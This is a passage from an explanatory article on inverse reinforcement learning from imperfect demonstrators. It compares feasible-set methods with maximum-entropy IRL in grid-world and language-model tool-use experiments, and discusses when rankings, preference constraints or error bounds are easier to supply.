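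Bad demonstrators can therefore satisfy the coverage condition, but only if someone knows almost exactly how much each one loses. A correct but loose bound on that loss is not enough. Kim and colleagues also prove that a finite number of demonstrators can satisfy the condition, but they do not show how many are needed.

### Twenty portals on a grid

To test the theory, Kim and colleagues used a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, which carry an agent from one square to another. In the harder test, each demonstrator knew about one portal and walked as if the others did not exist, so adding demonstrators improved coverage without making any of them better. In the easier test, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to a perfect demonstrator. Each demonstrator provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and the results are averages over 20 random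 maps.

The comparison method was maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational and fits one reward to make all their recorded actions as likely as possible. The score is the loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, so lower is better.

| Test | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
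| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Growing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

With one demonstrator, the two tests are the same task, so the differences of 0.03 to 0.04 in that column show roughly how large the random variation is. Maximum-entropy IRL's change from 0.564 to 0.550 is well within that variation. When each demonstrator knows one portal, 19 out of 20 walk past any portal worth using. A method that fits the pooled demonstrations treats this as evidence against the portal. The feasible-set method lets each demonstrator miss portals, as long as her total loss stays within her bound.

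Every bound was 0.1, even for the perfect demonstrator, so the method did not need to know which demonstrators were better. This is encouraging for users who can give only one rough bound for all demonstrators. If the experiment scaled rewards as the theory does, the simple condition for shrinkage could not have held once the demonstrators had used ten state-action pairs. The improvement must then have come from constraints that the condition does not cover.

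One weakness of the score is that a uniform reward gets a perfect zero, because every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues guard against this by choosing the reward in the feasible set under which the demonstrators outperform a known bad policy, such as choosing actions at random, by the largest margin. But the score does not measure how well an agent trained on the learned reward would perform under the true one.

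### Five tools and a language model

The second experiment tested whether the idea works with a neural network. The task was to answer arithmetic questions by chaining one to five calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote the placeholder "unknown" in place of the other four. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers, and replaced the strict constraints with penalties for breaking them.

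They then gave the model pairs of answers to 200 new questions, one correct and the other with a single tool name replaced. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the correct answer got the higher score. Averaged over one to five demonstrators, it was 0.702 for the feasible-set method and 0.323 for maximum-entropy IRL. The feasible-set method's win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five.

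Random scores would win half the time, so maximum-entropy IRL did worse than chance. (The paper gives 0.5 as the win rate of a constant reward, but its formula counts ties as losses, so a constant reward would get 0.) The win rate measures only whether the reward model recognises a correct answer, not whether a model trained with this reward would write one.

The comparison was also uneven because only the feasible-set method received known bad answers, in which every tool name was "unknown". A demonstrator's answer differs from these only where she used the right tool, so comparing them reveals the correct parts. Maximum-entropy IRL had only the demonstrators' answers, in which four out of five people wrote "unknown" for any given tool. Part of the gain may therefore come from the bad examples rather than the bounds. Testing both methods with the bad examples would show how much.

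### From bounds back to preferences

The feasible-set method can also use a statement that one demonstrator is better than another. If demonstrator $i$ outperforms demonstrator $j$ by at least $\epsilon_{ij}$, the program adds

$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\big[d_i(s,a) - d_j(s,a)\big] \;\ge\; \epsilon_{ij} .$$

This is the 2013 advice constraint with demonstrators in place of states or actions, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ plays the role of the hardness $\delta$. A positive gap rules out the uniform reward, as a positive hardness does. Gaps also add up along a chain. If Ann beats Ben by 0.1 and Ben beats Carl by 0.2, every remaining reward must separate the best and worst policies by at least 0.3. In the commute example, stating that the back-street driver does better by any positive amount excludes the jam reward, however loose the bounds are.

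The 2024 linear program of Kim and colleagues links the two approaches by combining demonstrations from one nearly optimal expert with comparisons between trajectories. Each comparison becomes a linear constraint that lets the preferred trajectory be worse than the other by up to a chosen amount. This allowance has the same effect as a negative $\delta$ in the 2013 program, so a few wrong comparisons need not exclude the true reward. If people can say how much better one trajectory is, the program can instead require it to be better by a minimum amount.

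The 2024 experiments used random problems with ten states and two actions, and 200 runs for each sample size. Adding comparisons to the demonstrations improved the learned behaviour, and graded answers helped more than simple choices. When the learner had only comparisons, the linear program's error fell faster than the error of a method that assumes Boltzmann-rational judges. But the simulated judge always picked the better trajectory, which favoured the linear program because it assumes the judge's answers are correct. The test does not show which method would do better with judges who make random mistakes.

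All of these programs need someone to set the allowances. For comparisons, the 2024 paper suggests starting with a large allowance and reducing it until the feasible set becomes trivial or empty. This detects judgements that contradict each other, but misses those that are consistently wrong. When the error bounds are unknown, the 2026 paper recommends lowering them gradually while checking the agent's performance. That works if the user can recognise good performance, which again requires knowledge from outside the recordings.

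### When rankings and bounds are easier to get than advice

Rankings are easier to give than action preferences when people can tell which result was better but not which decisions were right. A spectator can see which of two sailing boats finished first without knowing how either should have steered, but an adviser who gives action preferences has to know that. Ranking also suits large collections of recordings that already come with scores, finishing times or accident reports.

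Ranking demonstrators is harder when they have different strengths. The five demonstrators in the language-model test each knew a different tool, so they could not be ordered from best to worst. Luck can also distort a ranking of single trips, as it can distort a comparison of two trips.

An error bound suits demonstrators with different strengths, because several people can have the same bound. It also suits organisations that test their staff regularly. But the bound is in units of a reward that is still unknown. A racing team can measure that a junior driver is two seconds slower per lap. To turn this into a bound, the team has to know how much two seconds matter compared with tyre wear and crash risk, which is much of what IRL is supposed to find out. Preference advice with $\delta = 0$ does not require such a number.

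Neither rankings nor bounds help correct a mistake that all the demonstrators share. If every recorded driver rolls through stop signs, a ranking of the drivers contains no information about stopping, and a reward that ignores stop signs fits even the tightest bounds. An adviser who doesn't share the mistake can correct it with one remark.
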